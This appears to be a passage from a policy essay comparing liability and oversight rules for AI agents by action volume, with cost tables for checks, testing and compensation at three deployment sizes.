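Anthropic used an AI model to classify the calls from limited information. Only 0.8% were classified as irreversible, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, so the shares could be quite different in customer service. If the 0.8% share applied to the retailer, its agent would take 80, 80,000 or 8 million irreversible actions a year at the three volumes.

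The most practical measure is probably the number of actions that change something outside the agent's own workspace, with a separate, lower threshold for irreversible ones. Closing a customer's account would count, but looking it up would not. A regulator would have to treat a command that closes 500 accounts as 500 actions, or companies could avoid the threshold by batching actions.

A company could get around any of the six measures by dividing its agent's work among subsidiaries, so the law should add up the actions of firms under common control. When setting the developer's duties, the law should also add up the agent's actions across unrelated customers.

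### The three rules compared

The costs below again assume one error in 100,000 actions, a $2,000 loss, and a $500,000 test programme that halves the error rate. They also assume an automated check costs a third of a cent per action and stops half of the harmful actions. That is a smaller share than Anthropic's check caught, because customer service may be harder to judge. The per-output view appears twice because a legislature could enforce it through inspection or liability.

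| Rule | Duty | 10,000 actions | 10 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per output, by inspection | Have a person check every action | $3,300 | $3.3 million | $333 million |
| Per output, by strict liability | Compensate every injured customer | $200 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Per deployment | Buy the test programme and check up to 30,000 actions | $503,000 | $510,000 | $510,000 |
| Total expected harm | Buy each precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents | $33 for the automated check | $33,000 for the automated check | $3.8 million for the automated check and the test programme |

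Inspection costs more than the harm at every volume, even if reviewers never miss anything. The figures under strict liability are what each retailer would pay if it took no precautions. But the largest retailer would do better to spend the $3.8 million, which would cut its compensation from $20 million to $5 million. Strict liability therefore leads to the same precautions as the total-harm rule, provided that injured customers collect their compensation.

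The per-deployment rule suits the largest retailer fairly well, but it leaves out the automated check, so $10 million of harm remains. For the other two retailers, the rule costs more than the harm it prevents.

The total-harm rule has the most sensible costs, but those costs don't include the work of finding the error rate. If the retailer with 10 million actions had to show on its own that its agent harms fewer than 100 customers a year, it would need 300,000 checks. These would cost $100,000, half as much as the harm.

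### A mixed rule

A legislature could combine the three rules. Every agent would have to meet a minimum standard from its first action: an automated check, a record of what it did, a way to stop it, and compensation for anyone it harmed. The developer would have to test the agent before release. Random checks and reports would begin at 5 million actions a year and increase at 500 million.

Because the developer is responsible for the test, its customers share the cost. If its agents take 5 billion actions a year, a $500,000 programme adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each action. The table is based on a cost of $5,000 to prepare a report.

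| Duty | 10,000 actions | 10 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check on every action | $33 | $33,000 | $3.3 million |
| Share of the developer's test | $1 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Random checks of all actions | None | 30,000 checks, $10,000 | 300,000 checks, $100,000 |
| Random checks of irreversible actions | None | 30,000 checks, $10,000 | 300,000 checks, $100,000 |
| Regular reports | None | One a year, $5,000 | Four a year, $20,000 |
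| Total for precautions | $34 | $59,000 | $3.6 million |
| Compensation for remaining harm | $50 | $50,000 | $5 million |

At each volume, precautions and compensation together cost less than the harm the agent would have caused without them. The smallest retailer's customers benefit from the developer's test, which the retailer could never have afforded. The automated check is the largest expense, and after the developer's test it prevents only half a cent of harm for each third of a cent spent. If the check stopped much less than half of the remaining harm, the law should not require it for ordinary actions.

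The random checks can reveal faults but don't prevent them by themselves. The number of checks also has to allow for reviewers who miss errors. If a retailer's employees catch half of the planted errors, it needs twice as many checks, which would raise the middle retailer's sampling costs from $20,000 to $40,000. The higher cost would give retailers a reason to train their reviewers or let them work more slowly.

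Some companies would still stay just below a threshold. But crossing one at 5 million actions would cost a retailer $25,000 a year in checks and reports, compared with $500,000 if it had to buy the whole test programme at that point. A regulator could reduce this jump in cost further by increasing the number of checks gradually.

Volume should not be the only trigger, because the agent that adjusts a chemical plant ten times a year would fall below every threshold in the table. The rule should require a qualified person to approve every action that could kill someone or cause a very large loss. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spent a full day checking each of the ten adjustments, the plant would pay about $8,000 a year.
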